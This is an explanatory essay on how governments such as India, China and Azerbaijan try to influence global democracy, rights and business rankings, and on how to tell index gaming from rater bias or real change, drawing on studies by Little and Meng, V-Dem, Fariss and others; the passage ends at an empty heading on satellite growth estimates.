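Some governments try to change how raters measure their conduct rather than change the conduct itself. India's attempt is unusually well documented because journalists obtained internal files from a government programme that tracks the country's place on about 30 global indices.

### India's index programme

On 5 February 2020, Rajiv Gauba, then India's cabinet secretary and most senior civil servant, called for a unit to monitor these indices. The Reporters' Collective, a group of investigative journalists in India, used government documents to reconstruct what followed. Officials divided 30 indices among at least 19 ministries and departments. The women's ministry took the Global Hunger Index, and the Law Ministry's legislative department took the Democracy Index of the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), a sister company of *The Economist*.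 Each ministry broke its index into components and looked for any that relied on old data, unofficial sources or opinion polls.

The programme's stated aims include better services, reform and "improving India's global ranking", according to *Global Indices for Reforms and Growth*, a page by NITI Aayog, the government think tank that coordinates the programme. The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Global Indices for Reforms and Growth (GIRG)* adds that the goal is "not just to improve ranking". In December 2025 a minister told parliament that the programme covered 26 indices and 17 lead ministries, according to IANS's *Govt follows methodology consistent with global standards to compile key data*. The ministries must press publishers to use the latest official data, but they must also find out where India performs badly and fix it.

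The programme's dashboard displays India's published ranks, lets ministries build Indian versions of the indices for comparing states, and tracks reforms. NITI Aayog's *Global Indices for Reforms and Growth (GIRG) Dashboard Approach and Methodology* awards 3 points for a finished reform, 1 for a reform in progress and −1 for an overdue reform, and weights high-priority reforms four times as heavily as low-priority ones. A state therefore earns points for finishing a reform whether or not the reform helps anyone.

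Indian ministries approached several index publishers. In February 2020 the women's ministry wrote to the two charities behind the Global Hunger Index, arguing that newer data would lift India from 102nd place to 91st. The charities replied that they had used data available up to July 2019 for all countries, and would consider the survey India preferred, which came out that October, for the next edition. The government also complained that three of the index's four components concern children under five, who make up 11.5 percent of the population. But at an internal meeting that November, officials acknowledged that wasting, stunting and child mortality were "significantly high".

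India's approach to the EIU also failed. openDemocracy's *Inside India's battle to control the democracy narrative* describes a 2021 video call between India's High Commission in London and Fung Siu, the EIU's principal economist for Asia. Siu explained the EIU's method and, according to the High Commission's own record, "politely but firmly declined" its offer of data and research.

Asking a publisher how its index works is ordinary diplomacy, but looking for the people who supply its judgements is more worrying. In the final part of its investigation, The Reporters' Collective found that the government had traced seven researchers in India who had contributed to the Democracy Index and named them in its files. The Collective reported no threats against them, but a researcher who learns that officials keep such a list has a reason to soften the next answer or decline to give one.

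Staffan Lindberg, V-Dem's director, told openDemocracy that two well-known Indian professors had left the project's international advisory board because the ruling BJP and its supporters had harassed them. He said one of them was "more or less thrown out" of a university. This is one side's account, but Lindberg dealt with both professors.

None of this has stopped India's scores from falling. Freedom House gave the country 77 points out of 100 in 2018, 66 in 2022, and 62 in the 2026 edition. India also fell from 100th to 105th place on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index in a year, according to The Wire's *Democracy Declines Globally, India Among Largest Electoral Autocracies*. India has tried to influence these two indicators but has not managed to game them, unless its scores would otherwise have fallen further.

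### What the Law Ministry's own papers found

The Law Ministry was responsible for answering the Democracy Index and the World Justice Project's Rule of Law Index, but in its briefing papers, which the Collective obtained, unnamed writers conceded part of the criticism. They wrote that "India's investigating agencies have become politicised" and complained that "law-breakers become law-makers", meaning that people with criminal records win office. They also called for changes to election spending.

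The passages the Collective quotes only partly support its presentation of the papers as an endorsement of the indices' findings. The papers admit to criminals in politics and costly elections, but India had both problems long before Narendra Modi became prime minister in 2014, so they help to explain a low score but not a falling one. The remark about investigators is closer to the critics' case, since opposition parties accuse the government of using those agencies against them. The same papers dismissed the Democracy Index as a perception survey of "low direct value".

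Other officials were less interested. Most of those invited to a June 2021 meeting on the index stayed away. The education department first asked for clarification about adult literacy, one of the index's components, and later wanted it dropped. A senior Law Ministry official invited ministries to suggest measures of their own, such as GDP growth. The Election Commission sent a 14-page report that praised the scale of India's elections but repeated its warning about electoral bonds, a scheme for anonymous political donations that the Supreme Court struck down in 2024.

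Internal papers like these are valuable because officials wrote them for colleagues and had little reason to flatter a foreign rater, but monitors can seldom get them. Audit reports, court judgments and election commissions' recommendations are easier to find and can also show whether a government privately accepts what it denies in public.

### The planned democracy index

In March 2024 Al Jazeera reported that India's government had asked the Observer Research Foundation, a think tank in Delhi, to prepare a democracy index. According to The Wire's summary, the report cited two unnamed people involved in the discussions, one of whom expected the index to be published within weeks. NITI Aayog replied that it was "not in the process of developing any Democracy Index", which does not rule out work by another part of government. openDemocracy later reported, citing an unnamed official, that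 work had begun in early 2023. The Collective could not confirm the plan. It found in December 2024 that the foundation had published no such index, and none seems to have appeared since.

A different Indian ranking, the Responsible Nations Index, did appear in January 2026. The World Intellectual Foundation produced it with Jawaharlal Nehru University and the Indian Institute of Management Mumbai. It covers how states treat their citizens, the environment and the rest of the world, and is not a democracy index. Business Today's *Ahead of the US, China, Japan, India ranks 16th in new global* (2026) reported that India came 16th of 154 countries and the United States 66th. India's high rank does not prove that anyone designed the index to flatter the country.

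A rival index can be useful. Organisations in Europe and North America produce about 95 percent of global performance indicators, so a careful index from Delhi could catch things the others miss. Readers should check whether its publisher released the method before calculating the ranks, and whether an outsider can reproduce those ranks from public data. They should also check whether the sponsoring country ever scores badly on any measure.

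### Where India's criticism is fair

Sanyal and Arora (2022) make the Indian case most fully in *Why India Does Poorly on Global Perception Indices*. Both worked for the prime minister's Economic Advisory Council, which published the paper but did not endorse it. They examined Freedom House, the EIU and V-Dem, whose scores all feed into the World Bank's governance indicators and, through them, into credit ratings.

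One of their best points is that missing surveys make comparisons between India's score and other countries' scores less reliable. The EIU answers some of its questions from opinion polls, chiefly the World Values Survey, and relies on experts where it has no poll. The latest such survey for India dated from 2012, so India's score rested on experts alone, while scores for other countries also drew on what their citizens had said.

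They also object that readers cannot tell who the experts are. Freedom House names its analysts, but they write that it does not make clear each one's nationality and expertise. Some questions also suit some countries better than others. For example, India and the United States both score zero on V-Dem's component for the use of referendums, while Belarus and Cuba score higher.

Other arguments are weaker. Sanyal and Arora call it arbitrary that Freedom House rated India Partly Free both during the Emergency of 1975–76, when the government suspended elections and jailed opponents, and from 1991 to 1996, which they describe as years of economic liberalisation. But in the later period there was also an insurgency in Kashmir, and there were riots after the destruction of the Ayodhya mosque in 1992. Two periods can fall into the same broad category without being equally bad. Sanyal and Arora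 also find it odd that Northern Cyprus, which only Turkey recognises, scores 77. But Freedom House rates how free the people there are, which does not depend on recognition by other states.

Sanyal and Arora's most important complaint is about the change in India's scores. Between 2018 and 2022 Freedom House lowered India's score on ten of its 25 questions and raised none. As evidence on minority representation, it noted that Muslims held 5 percent of seats in the lower house but made up 14 percent of the population. Sanyal and Arora reply that the number of Muslim members had risen from 22 to 27. This is a good reply if Freedom House used the 5 percent figure to justify a lower score, because a long-standing gap cannot explain a new decline. But it does not address the other nine reductions, which covered subjects such as the courts, the press and freedom of assembly.

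### Whose judgement the ratings reflect

People suspected Freedom House of favouring America's friends before Modi took office, and good evidence supports the suspicion for the early decades. From the 1970s until a team took over in 1990, the social scientist Raymond Gastil produced the ratings almost alone, with uncredited help from his wife, Jeanette. He said he relied on "hunches and intuitions".

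*The Politics of Rating Freedom* (Bush, 2017) draws on Freedom House's archives, interviews and a statistical analysis of bias to explain why the organization's ratings became so influential. The political scientist Sarah Bush attributes their influence to ideological affinity, meaning that people trust a rating that defines and scores freedom much as they would themselves. She argues that American officials liked the ratings for that reason, and weaker states had to take notice because American officials used them. Her Washington Post article, *Should we trust democracy ratings?*, adds that countries aligned with US foreign policy tend to do better in Freedom House's ratings than in Polity, an academic measure. Portugal was already lobbying to improve the score of the Azores in 1974.

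*Testing for a Political Bias in Freedom House Democracy Scores* compared Freedom House's ratings with several other democracy indices and reached a similar result. It found consistent evidence of a substantial bias towards US-friendly states before 1989, and weaker, less consistent evidence afterwards. The early ratings therefore deserve more suspicion than recent ones. Polity and the other indices may have their own biases, so the gap between two indices doesn't measure the error in either one.

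A rater's nationality can matter as much as alliances. For *National Identity and Democracy Ratings* (2024), Bush and Platas asked Ugandan and foreign specialists in 2019 to answer Freedom House's 25 questions about Uganda. They invited 220 people, and 118 answered at least some questions. Bush and Platas then excluded anyone who could not name the speaker of Uganda's parliament.

Ugandan experts rated Uganda about 11 points out of 100 higher than the foreigners did. The two groups did not differ on elections or on how the government functions. Most of the disagreement concerned civil liberties, especially personal autonomy. The Ugandans' average score for civil liberties was 34 out of 60 and the foreigners' was 26. Both are above the Millennium Challenge Corporation's pass mark of 25, but a somewhat harsher set of foreigners would have failed Uganda.

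Bush and Platas do not claim to know which group was right. The Ugandans followed more local news and knew more about the country's politics, but they may also have judged the country more leniently because it was their own. The exercise also left out Freedom House's review meetings, which might have narrowed the gap between the groups.

They then looked at V-Dem, which records whether its experts are nationals of the country they rate. Across 71 indicators, nationals were more favourable than foreigners on 43, more critical on 14 and no different on 14. In rich countries, nationals gave more generous ratings than foreigners did, but in poor countries foreigners were slightly more generous. This supports the Indian complaint that ratings may flatter the West, but not the idea that foreigners generally mark poor countries down.

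It also complicates the case against V-Dem, which deliberately recruits most of its experts from among nationals of the countries they rate. The sociologist Salvatore Babones, a prominent defender of India's record, complained to openDemocracy that V-Dem's experts on India are mostly people in India, whose mood has soured since the BJP took power. Hiring more Indians would address the possible criticism that the raters are ignorant foreigners, but not that they are disappointed locals.

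Local experts are also easier to intimidate. Suppose five of them would score a country at 30, 32, 34, 50 and 54, for an average of 40. If harassment drives out the two harshest, the average rises to 46, even though no expert has changed a score. A model like V-Dem's can adjust for coders who are strict about every country, but it cannot recover what the two who left knew about this one. Raters should therefore record how many experts refuse or resign each year, and ask why.

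### Telling an objection from lobbying

A sound objection to a method applies to every country. The person raising it is willing to do so in public and accepts the result even when it lowers their own country's score. Lobbying usually fails at least one of these tests.

The request for newer hunger data was reasonable in principle, but it should have covered every country, because updating only India's data would compare its latest year with other countries' older ones. Before writing, Indian officials had calculated how much India's rank would improve, and had noted among themselves that the consistency of the survey they were recommending was "unclear". The charities answered with a common cut-off date and a review before the next edition, which kept the sound part of the request. GDP growth, by contrast, does not belong in a democracy index, regardless of which country benefits.

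Sanyal and Arora's call for more openness about experts is general and public, and following it could expose weak assessments of countries that now score well. But publishing experts' names would help officials who trace researchers. A rater can meet most of the demand by publishing how many experts it used for each country, their fields and how many are nationals of that country, as long as the group is large enough that individuals can't be identified.

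The last test is the hardest to apply, since governments seldom campaign for changes that hurt them. A rater can apply it by asking the government to write down its proposed rule before anyone works out the new ranks, then using that rule for every country. If the government withdraws its proposal once it sees the result, the rater has learned what the proposal was for. If it accepts a lower score, the rater should take its next complaint more seriously. A rater should check an objection carefully if it fails this test, but shouldn't reject it for that reason alone.

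### Data changed after the report was finished

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easily firms could operate in them. It measured regulation rather than liberty, but an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale gives an unusually full account of how a rater can yield to pressure. India had shown how much the ranking mattered to governments. It rose from 142nd place in 2014 to 63rd in 2019, which openDemocracy attributes partly to small procedural changes aimed at the two cities the Bank examined.

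*Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) describes what happened at the World Bank when China was about to fall from 78th to 85th in the 2018 ranking. Chinese officials had complained for months that the ranking ignored their reforms. The Bank was negotiating an increase in its capital and needed the support of its large shareholders. On 16 October 2017, a manager approved the final report for printing, with China ranked 85th. The next day, aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked how China's rank might improve.

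Staff tried adding Hong Kong's data, which would have put China 70th, but Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled this out for political reasons. They also considered using the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's results instead of an average, but dropped the idea because it would have lifted other countries measured in two cities too.

Finally, a small group looked for data points that someone could reasonably question and that could be changed with the "least damage" elsewhere. They changed three, on starting a business, legal rights and paying taxes. China's score rose by nearly a point and its rank returned to 78. Each change was small, and at least one had some support because experts disagreed about a Chinese law. The problem was that the staff had reopened only China's answers, and did so to reach a particular rank.

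The investigators found a similar episode in the 2020 edition. A draft ranked Jordan as the most improved country and Saudi Arabia second. After a check confirmed Jordan's data, staff raised Saudi Arabia's score to put it ahead. Saudi Arabia was buying advice from the Bank, some of it on subjects that *Doing Business* scored.

Machen and colleagues said their review did not imply misconduct by Chinese or other government officials. According to niepelt.ch's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*, Georgieva rejected their account of her role. She remained head of the International Monetary Fund. The World Bank discontinued the report on 16 September 2021 (World Bank, 2021).

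A rater that needs something from a government may favour it in the ratings even if the government never makes an improper request. Outsiders can check for this by comparing the rater's drafts, where they exist, with the published version. Late changes deserve an explanation if they affect only one country, leave scores clustered just above a threshold or restore last year's rank. A log of every change after sign-off, with a name and a reason, would help the rater's own staff spot the same patterns easily.

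### Favours for the assessors

Azerbaijan put more direct pressure on the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation it had joined in 2001. The Council's parliamentary assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, reports on whether member states keep their commitments. It appointed the German politician Christoph Strässer to report on political prisoners in Azerbaijan, but the Azerbaijani government refused him a visa. In January 2013 the assembly rejected his draft resolution by 125 votes to 79.

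In 2012 the European Stability Initiative, a research group, described how Azerbaijan courted assembly members with expensive gifts and trips, a practice it called "caviar diplomacy". Italian prosecutors later traced more than €2 million from Azerbaijan to Luca Volontè, who had led the assembly's largest political group. In 2018 three investigators appointed by the assembly reported strong suspicions that some members had engaged in corruption. A Milan court convicted Volontè of bribery in January 2021, at first instance.

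The evidence that money changed hands is much stronger than the evidence that it decided the vote. Strässer's resolution lost by 46 votes, and some members had other reasons to oppose it, such as doubts about the definition of a political prisoner. But a group leader can influence many votes besides his own. The defeat also mattered beyond the assembly, because other raters use reports adopted by respected bodies as evidence.

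Monitors can compare assessors' votes and reports with their declared travel, gifts and outside income, and look for people whose view of one country changed abruptly. The refused visa was also a warning, because a government that keeps one assessor out while entertaining others is choosing who will judge it.

### Complaints that never arrive

Under China's petition system, citizens with a grievance, such as a seized house or unpaid wages, may petition higher authorities, and many travel to Beijing after local offices fail them. For years the central government ranked provinces by how many of their residents petitioned there outside the approved channels, and a high number could damage local officials' careers.

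The ranking should have encouraged officials to settle grievances, but many found it easier to stop people from petitioning. They sent staff to Beijing to intercept petitioners, and held some in unofficial "black jails" in hostels and guesthouses. Human Rights Watch reported in 2009 that local governments paid the operators 150 to 300 yuan a day for each person held. The ranking therefore could not distinguish officials who had few petitions because they settled grievances from those who detained petitioners.

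The central government dropped the ranking in 2013, but activists continued to report interceptions. The ranking was therefore probably not the only cause, and local officials may also have feared embarrassment or unrest. The case is still stronger evidence than most, because the people detained were the ones whose complaints would have been counted.

The same danger applies to any liberty indicator that relies on complaints, including counts of torture allegations. Monitors should compare the number of complaints with the conditions that usually produce them. If petitions about land seizures fall by half while the seizures continue at the same rate, they should check whether petitioners can still travel, find a lawyer and get home safely.

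### Cuts to monitors and their sources

Raters can also lose information when their funders withdraw. Freedom House had long depended on the US government for most of its income. North by Northwestern's *The politics of rating freedom*, an undated student report of a talk by Bush, put the share at about 75 percent. After the Trump administration froze foreign aid in January 2025 and then cancelled much of it, Freedom House lost grants and laid off staff.

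*Freedom in the World* takes no government money, and its 2026 edition used slightly more analysts than the 128 of 2022 to cover almost the same number of places. The greater risk is to the people those analysts rely on. Reporters Without Borders, citing a fact sheet from the US aid agency, reported that in 2023 the agency had supported 707 independent news outlets and 279 civil society groups working on the media. When such an outlet closes, arrests in its town may go unrecorded, making the country look less repressive to analysts in Washington.

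The US State Department's annual human rights reports have changed more visibly. Congress requires them, and for decades they covered nearly every country at length. The reports on 2024, published in August 2025, were far shorter, and dropped or cut back sections on corruption, freedom of assembly, and discrimination against women and minorities, among other subjects. The department said the changes removed repetition and kept the reports to what the law requires.

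The change is clearest for El Salvador. The report on 2023 listed unlawful killings, torture and harsh prison conditions among the country's significant problems. The next one found "no credible reports of significant human rights abuses", although El Salvador was still under the state of emergency that the government had used to jail tens of thousands of people. In March 2025 El Salvador had begun holding people deported from the United States. This gave the US government a reason to soften the report, but does not prove that the two governments agreed to exchange a softer report for the use of a prison.

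In November 2025 the department told embassies to treat several more policies as human rights violations in the next round of reports, including diversity programmes in hiring and state funding for abortion. Reports covering different years will therefore differ in what counts as a violation as well as in length.

Scholars turn these reports into data. The Political Terror Scale, which grades state violence from 1 to 5, uses them alongside reports from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, and the CIRIGHTS dataset also draws on them heavily. If coders treat a missing section as a year without abuses, dozens of countries will seem to improve at once. Suppose a report on 2023 described 12 kinds of abuse, five of them in sections that the department then removed. If the report on 2024 describes only the other seven, the apparent improvement comes entirely from the cuts.

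Users can check whether dropped sections in the State Department's reports affect scores by recoding the older reports with only the sections that remain. They can also compare sources, because the Political Terror Scale publishes a separate score for each. If a country's score improves based on the State Department's reports but not on Amnesty's or Human Rights Watch's, the first thing to examine is what the department stopped covering.

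## Testing whether a score reflects gaming, real change or rater bias

The average democracy score from expert coders fell during the 2010s, while many objective indicators, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, stayed flat. Rulers may have switched to methods that experts notice but objective indicators don't capture, in which case the expert scores are right. Or the experts may have become more pessimistic and exaggerated the decline. Readers need to know which explanation is right, because expert scores and objective indicators can also disagree about a single country.

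### What the objective indicators show

In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng gathered objective indicators from around the world, mostly for 1980 to 2020. Ruling parties lost elections increasingly often until about 2000, and at a fairly steady rate afterwards. Winners' shares of votes and seats gradually fell. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached the end of their last permitted term 234 times. They seriously tried to stay in office in 60 of those cases and succeeded in 34. Such attempts did not become more common over the period.

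The figures on journalists were mixed. The number jailed had been rising since about 2000, while the number murdered fell after about 2008.

Little and Meng combined 12 of their election and constitutional indicators into an index. It kept rising slowly after 2000, while the averages from V-Dem and Freedom House later declined modestly. When they weighted countries by population, their index also fell from about 2018, though that result depended heavily on India and China. They warn against using the index to judge individual countries.

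### A model of coders and a model of rulers

Little and Meng built a model for each explanation. In the model of coders, something shifts every expert's judgement in the same direction, such as a wave of news reports about failing democracies. The average score then changes as follows:

Change in score = real change + change in the shared error

V-Dem's statistical model does not correct for this kind of error, because it assumes that coders' standards stay constant over time. Little and Meng found that the *New York Times* used the terms "democratic backsliding" and "democratic erosion" far more often in the 2010s. Newspapers would also use these terms more if democracy really were declining, so the increase is only weak evidence of bias.

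In the model of rulers, a leader chooses between blatant violations, such as banning a party, and subtle ones that are harder to document. Leaders may turn to subtle violations because the penalty for blatant ones has risen, or because they have become better at subtle ones. Little and Meng doubt both explanations. They see little sign that penalties have risen, and a higher penalty should also reduce violations overall, as it did in the earlier example of a ruler with two methods. If leaders had become better at subtle violations, they should be winning more elections by larger margins, but they are not.

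### Whether subtler rulers would win more often

The point about election results seriously challenges the claim that democracy has collapsed worldwide. It is weaker against the claim that democracy has declined moderately in a minority of countries, which is closer to what V-Dem's data show. *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024), a reply for V-Dem by Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, reported that 32 countries scored clearly lower on its Electoral Democracy Index in 2022 than in 2012. Eleven scored clearly higher, and more than 100 showed no clear change.

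Suppose ruling parties in 180 countries lose a third of elections, and 32 of them then halve their risk of losing. The worldwide rate of losses falls from 33.3 percent to 30.4 percent. With only 180 elections, chance typically moves the rate by about 3.5 points, so this decline could easily go unnoticed.

If governments became less popular, the rate of defeat could also stay the same despite unfair rules. If voters would have removed 40 of 100 governments in fair elections, and unfair rules saved seven of them, the rate would still be 33 percent. Little and Meng acknowledge that leaders may have governed worse while protecting themselves better, but say they know of no evidence for it. In their reply to critics, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), they add that attacks on democracy may backfire because voters punish them. Their data would count Orbán's defeat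 in 2026 as an ordinary loss for a ruling party, however unfair the campaign was.

### What the objective indicators leave out

Knutsen and colleagues also object that many of the indicators are very easy to score well on. On one, a legislature gets the top mark as long as its largest party holds less than 75 percent of the seats. A government can severely restrict its opponents before it loses points on such an indicator.

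China received a perfect score on Little and Meng's index from 1982 to 2017, including the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre. The index had only four indicators for China, and the score changed only when the country adopted presidential term limits and later removed them. Turkey received its highest score, 0.95, in 1980, the year of a military coup. These examples show why the index is unsuitable for ranking countries, as Little and Meng themselves say, but they do not prove that its worldwide trend is wrong.

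The missing data could affect the trend. Knutsen and colleagues found that 43 percent of the yearly country records lacked at least a quarter of the indicators. Records with gaps also tended to come from countries whose V-Dem scores were falling, so the averages may leave out some of the decline. But V-Dem's scores are the ones in dispute, so they are not enough on their own to show that this happened.

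Freedom House's objection concerns civil liberties. The Committee to Protect Journalists recorded 31 journalists killed in Russia before 2010 and six afterward, yet by 2023 independent Russian media survived only abroad. In Nicaragua the government oversaw the closure of 20 independent news outlets in 2021 and seized newspapers' ink and paper, actions that a count of journalists jailed or killed would not include.

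Freedom House's election scores rose slightly between 2006 and 2015. Most of the decline it recorded was in expression, association and the rule of law. Little and Meng therefore agree with Freedom House about elections more than the headlines suggest. Much of the remaining dispute is about freedoms that their indicators barely cover.

The philosopher Sharon Crasnow (2025), in *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science*, distinguishes the objectivity of the people making a judgement from whether a measure captures what it is meant to measure. Two strangers would agree on whether China's constitution had term limits, but their agreement would be little evidence of how free people were there.

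### Tests for gloomier raters

If general pessimism among raters were lowering scores, they should fall by similar amounts in most countries and on most questions. Knutsen and colleagues found that declines were concentrated in a minority of countries and were more common for censorship and the repression of civil society than for elections. This is evidence against a uniform bias, but weaker evidence against a bias that mainly affects vague questions or countries that are often in the news.

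V-Dem's experts can also change their old scores when they update a country, so experts who had become stricter might lower their scores for earlier years. Fewer than 1.4 percent of experts changed any score on the relevant questions, and those who did showed no consistent move towards pessimism. But an expert who has become stricter may apply the new standard only to the current year.

*Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* (Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues, 2024) tested whether V-Dem attracts unusually pessimistic people. It used a 2023 survey by Bright Line Watch, which regularly asks American political scientists about the state of democracy. The survey covered 13 countries, and 544 respondents answered its questions about V-Dem. Respondents whom V-Dem had invited to code gave higher average ratings than the others for 12 of the countries. Those willing to code gave higher ratings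 than those unwilling for all 13.

V-Dem therefore does not seem to select the most pessimistic political scientists. But Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues acknowledge that political scientists as a whole might be too pessimistic, and comparing some of them with others would not reveal that.

Other evidence suggests that American political scientists are too pessimistic, at least about the future. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Little compared forecasts with results for 69 events that would be bad for democracy, nearly all in the United States. Experts gave these events an average probability of about 45 percent, but only 22 percent happened. However, experts can be too pessimistic in their forecasts and still describe past events accurately. Pessimism also makes a score fall over time only if it grows, and these forecasts cannot show whether it grew because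 they covered different events each time.

### An experiment on V-Dem's own experts

Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) came closer to a direct test in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*. They surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, of whom 88 percent thought that democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. About half, chosen at random, answered a question about the world before one about the country they knew best, and the rest answered in the opposite order. If pessimism about the world affects judgements about individual countries, experts who answered the world question first should rate the country lower.

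Experts asked about the world first gave an average answer of 0.31 about their own country, compared with 0.35 for the others, on a scale from 0 (a substantial decline) to 1 (a substantial increase). The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.11 to 0.02, so the difference could be due to chance. Experts asked about the world first also rated trends in local restaurants 0.08 lower, which was statistically significant.

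The treatment was weak because everyone in the survey had already lived through years of news about democracy. Any pessimism this caused would have been present in both groups, and asking one group about the news a minute earlier could hardly have added much. The experiment is stronger evidence that a brief reminder has little effect than that years of bad news have no effect.

Marquardt and colleagues then compared the experts' opinions with the scores they had given V-Dem. Among experts rating the same country, those who were more negative about the world recorded somewhat larger declines on questions related to liberal democracy. Going from the most negative to the most positive view of the world was associated with a 0.09 difference in the recorded change, on a scale from −1 to 1. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that global pessimism plays a minor role at most.

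This effect is small compared with the whole scale, but not compared with the decline in dispute. The experts' view of the world averaged 0.18, where 0.5 is neutral. If the association were entirely causal, a neutral group would have recorded a change about 0.03 more positive (0.09 × 0.32). The average recorded change was −0.03, so pessimism could account for nearly all of it.

The association is unlikely to be entirely causal, though. Some experts probably judge the world by the country they know best, and opinions about that country predicted the scores more strongly. The survey is therefore consistent with a bias large enough to matter for the world average, but it does not show that one exists.

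Replacing the experts with AI would not remove the problem. *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (2025) found that combining the answers of two language models reduced the effect of the models' attitudes. But it concluded that language models could hardly replace human coders, because nobody knows in advance how strong those attitudes are or which way they lean.

### Predicting the scores from observable facts

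In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024), Weitzel, Gerring and two colleagues tried to keep recent expert judgement out of the comparison. They trained a machine-learning model to predict existing democracy scores from 26 observable facts, such as parties' vote shares and changes of government. The training data ended before 2000, when few people were talking about a worldwide decline in democracy. They then used the model to predict scores for later years from the same kinds of facts. Two of the four researchers also helped write V-Dem's reply.

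| Average score, from 0 to 1 | 2005 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| V-Dem's electoral index, actual | 0.518 | 0.494 |
| V-Dem's electoral index, predicted | 0.518 | 0.542 |
| Freedom House, actual | 0.586 | 0.526 |
| Freedom House, predicted | 0.607 | 0.641 |

The predicted V-Dem scores peaked at 0.553 in 2017 and then fell slightly, which suggests a later and smaller decline than the actual scores show. The predicted and actual Freedom House scores moved in opposite directions after 2005.

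Weitzel and colleagues suspect that Freedom House's method changed. Around its 2006 edition, Freedom House increased the number of analysts from 14 to 23 and reworded several questions and guidelines. A version of the model trained on data before 1988 also diverged from Freedom House's ratings in the early 1990s, around the time Raymond Gastil stopped producing them. A break that coincides with a change of raters or rules is a good reason to suspect that the measurement changed, but it does not show which version was more accurate.

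The smaller gap for V-Dem is harder to interpret. A government might learn to keep elections looking competitive while it weakens the press. The model was trained on data from a time when competitive elections usually went together with a freer press, so it would predict too high a score. Experts who score too harshly would produce the same gap. The countries with large gaps include Hungary, India and Turkey, where monitors have other reasons to suspect subtle suppression.

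Weitzel and colleagues reply that serious media restrictions should eventually help the ruling party win elections, which the model would detect. They also found that a version trained on earlier years could predict the downturns between the world wars and in the 1970s. But military coups caused about half of democratic breakdowns in the 1970s, according to research that Little and Meng cite, and elected leaders have caused about 90 percent of more recent ones. A model that detects coups may still miss a slow takeover by an elected leader.

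### When monitors become stricter

Ratings based on human rights reports showed almost no improvement in protection from torture, killing and political imprisonment over 35 years. In *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, Fariss (2014) argues that conditions improved but the reports became stricter, because monitors looked harder for abuse, looked in more places and counted more acts as abuse.

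Fariss gives examples of each change. Guatemalan state agents often made opponents disappear in the 1960s and 1970s, but Amnesty International did not document this until 1976. Later US State Department reports on Guatemala were much longer and more detailed than earlier ones. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights said that acts it had once classed as inhuman treatment could count as torture in future.

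Fariss's statistical model treats a country's respect for rights as an unknown level that several sources measure imperfectly. The model lets the cut-offs between categories change from year to year for ratings based on the annual reports, but keeps them fixed for records of events such as genocide and mass killing, because researchers update those records when new evidence about past events appears. If recorded mass killings decline while the report-based ratings stay flat, the model attributes the difference to rising standards. With this correction, estimated respect for rights improved over time, and countries that had ratified the UN Convention against Torture tended to have better records instead of worse ones.

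The correction assumes that mass killing and other abuses reflect the same underlying level of repression. If a government stops killing its opponents and instead tortures them without leaving marks, the fixed records will improve faster than its conduct. The model may then count this substitution as a stricter standard. Fariss provides strong evidence that standards rose, but the size of the correction is less certain.

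Monitors can also cover less, as the State Department did when it shortened its reports on 2024. Researchers who correct for stricter standards in older reports should not assume that the trend has continued.

### What remains undecided

Little and Meng say that none of the critics who replied disputes their finding that electoral competition held steady. They agree with these critics that democracy has declined in some countries. No test has directly measured whether experts' standards changed together, so it is still unknown how much of the fall in the world average comes from rulers undermining democracy more subtly and how much from experts scoring more strictly. Most of the data in the dispute end between 2020 and 2023, so they cannot show whether V-Dem's sharp downgrade of the United States for 2025 was too harsh.

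Readers can partly assess one country's score without settling the worldwide question. If a country's score fell by 0.20 while the average fell by 0.03, a bias that affects all countries equally probably explains at most a small part of that country's fall. A bias against that country could still explain the rest, so the reader needs evidence from the country itself.

### What each explanation predicts

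| Evidence | Gaming | Rater bias | Real improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted acts | Fall, often to just within a threshold | No change that matches the score | Fall |
| Uncounted acts against the same people | Rise, or continue while counted acts fall | No change that matches the score | Fall, or at least do not rise |
| Outcomes, such as whether critics can publish or win office | Little or no better | No change that matches the score | Better, though election results may lag |
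| Timing | Follows a new indicator, a review or an aid decision | Follows new raters, rules or news coverage, often in many countries at once | Follows a change in law or government, and lasts after attention moves on |

Suppose the number of journalists in a country's prisons falls from 20 to 5 in three years, while experts lower its press freedom score from 2.6 to 2.2 out of 4. The government may have replaced arrests with forms of repression that the count does not cover. Alternatively, the press may be freer and the experts' ratings too pessimistic.

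The rater should first check whether its own standards have changed. It can ask current experts to rescore the evidence from three years ago, with the date and old score removed. If they give it the original 2.6, their standards have probably not changed. If they give it the current score of 2.2, stricter standards could explain the whole fall. If they give it 2.5, stricter standards could explain 0.1 of the fall, leaving 0.3 to explain.

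This check works best if the experts cannot recognise the case. It does not detect changes in how much evidence monitors collect, and the newer file may be longer only because more people were looking. The rater should therefore compare the number and kind of sources in the two files, and repeat the scoring using only the sources that appear in both.

The next step is to find out what happened to the journalists who left prison, and to others like them. If tax cases against critical newspapers rose from 2 to 14 while similar businesses saw no increase, gaming becomes much more likely. If tax cases stayed at 2 and the journalists are publishing again, the improvement is probably real and the experts should explain their lower score. They may have a good reason, such as a new law that has frightened reporters into avoiding certain subjects.

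When acts that an indicator doesn't count are hard to find, the rater can check outcomes, such as whether newspapers still investigate ministers, whether they still reach their readers and whether the officials they expose face consequences. A government can influence these outcomes too, for instance by tolerating one harmless critical paper, so a single example proves little.

The rater should consider timing last, because it is easy to find a suggestive date after the fact. More than one explanation can be true, as when a government games the count while the experts grow stricter. The rater should then estimate each effect separately instead of choosing the explanation that fits best.

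### How satellites exposed inflated growth figures

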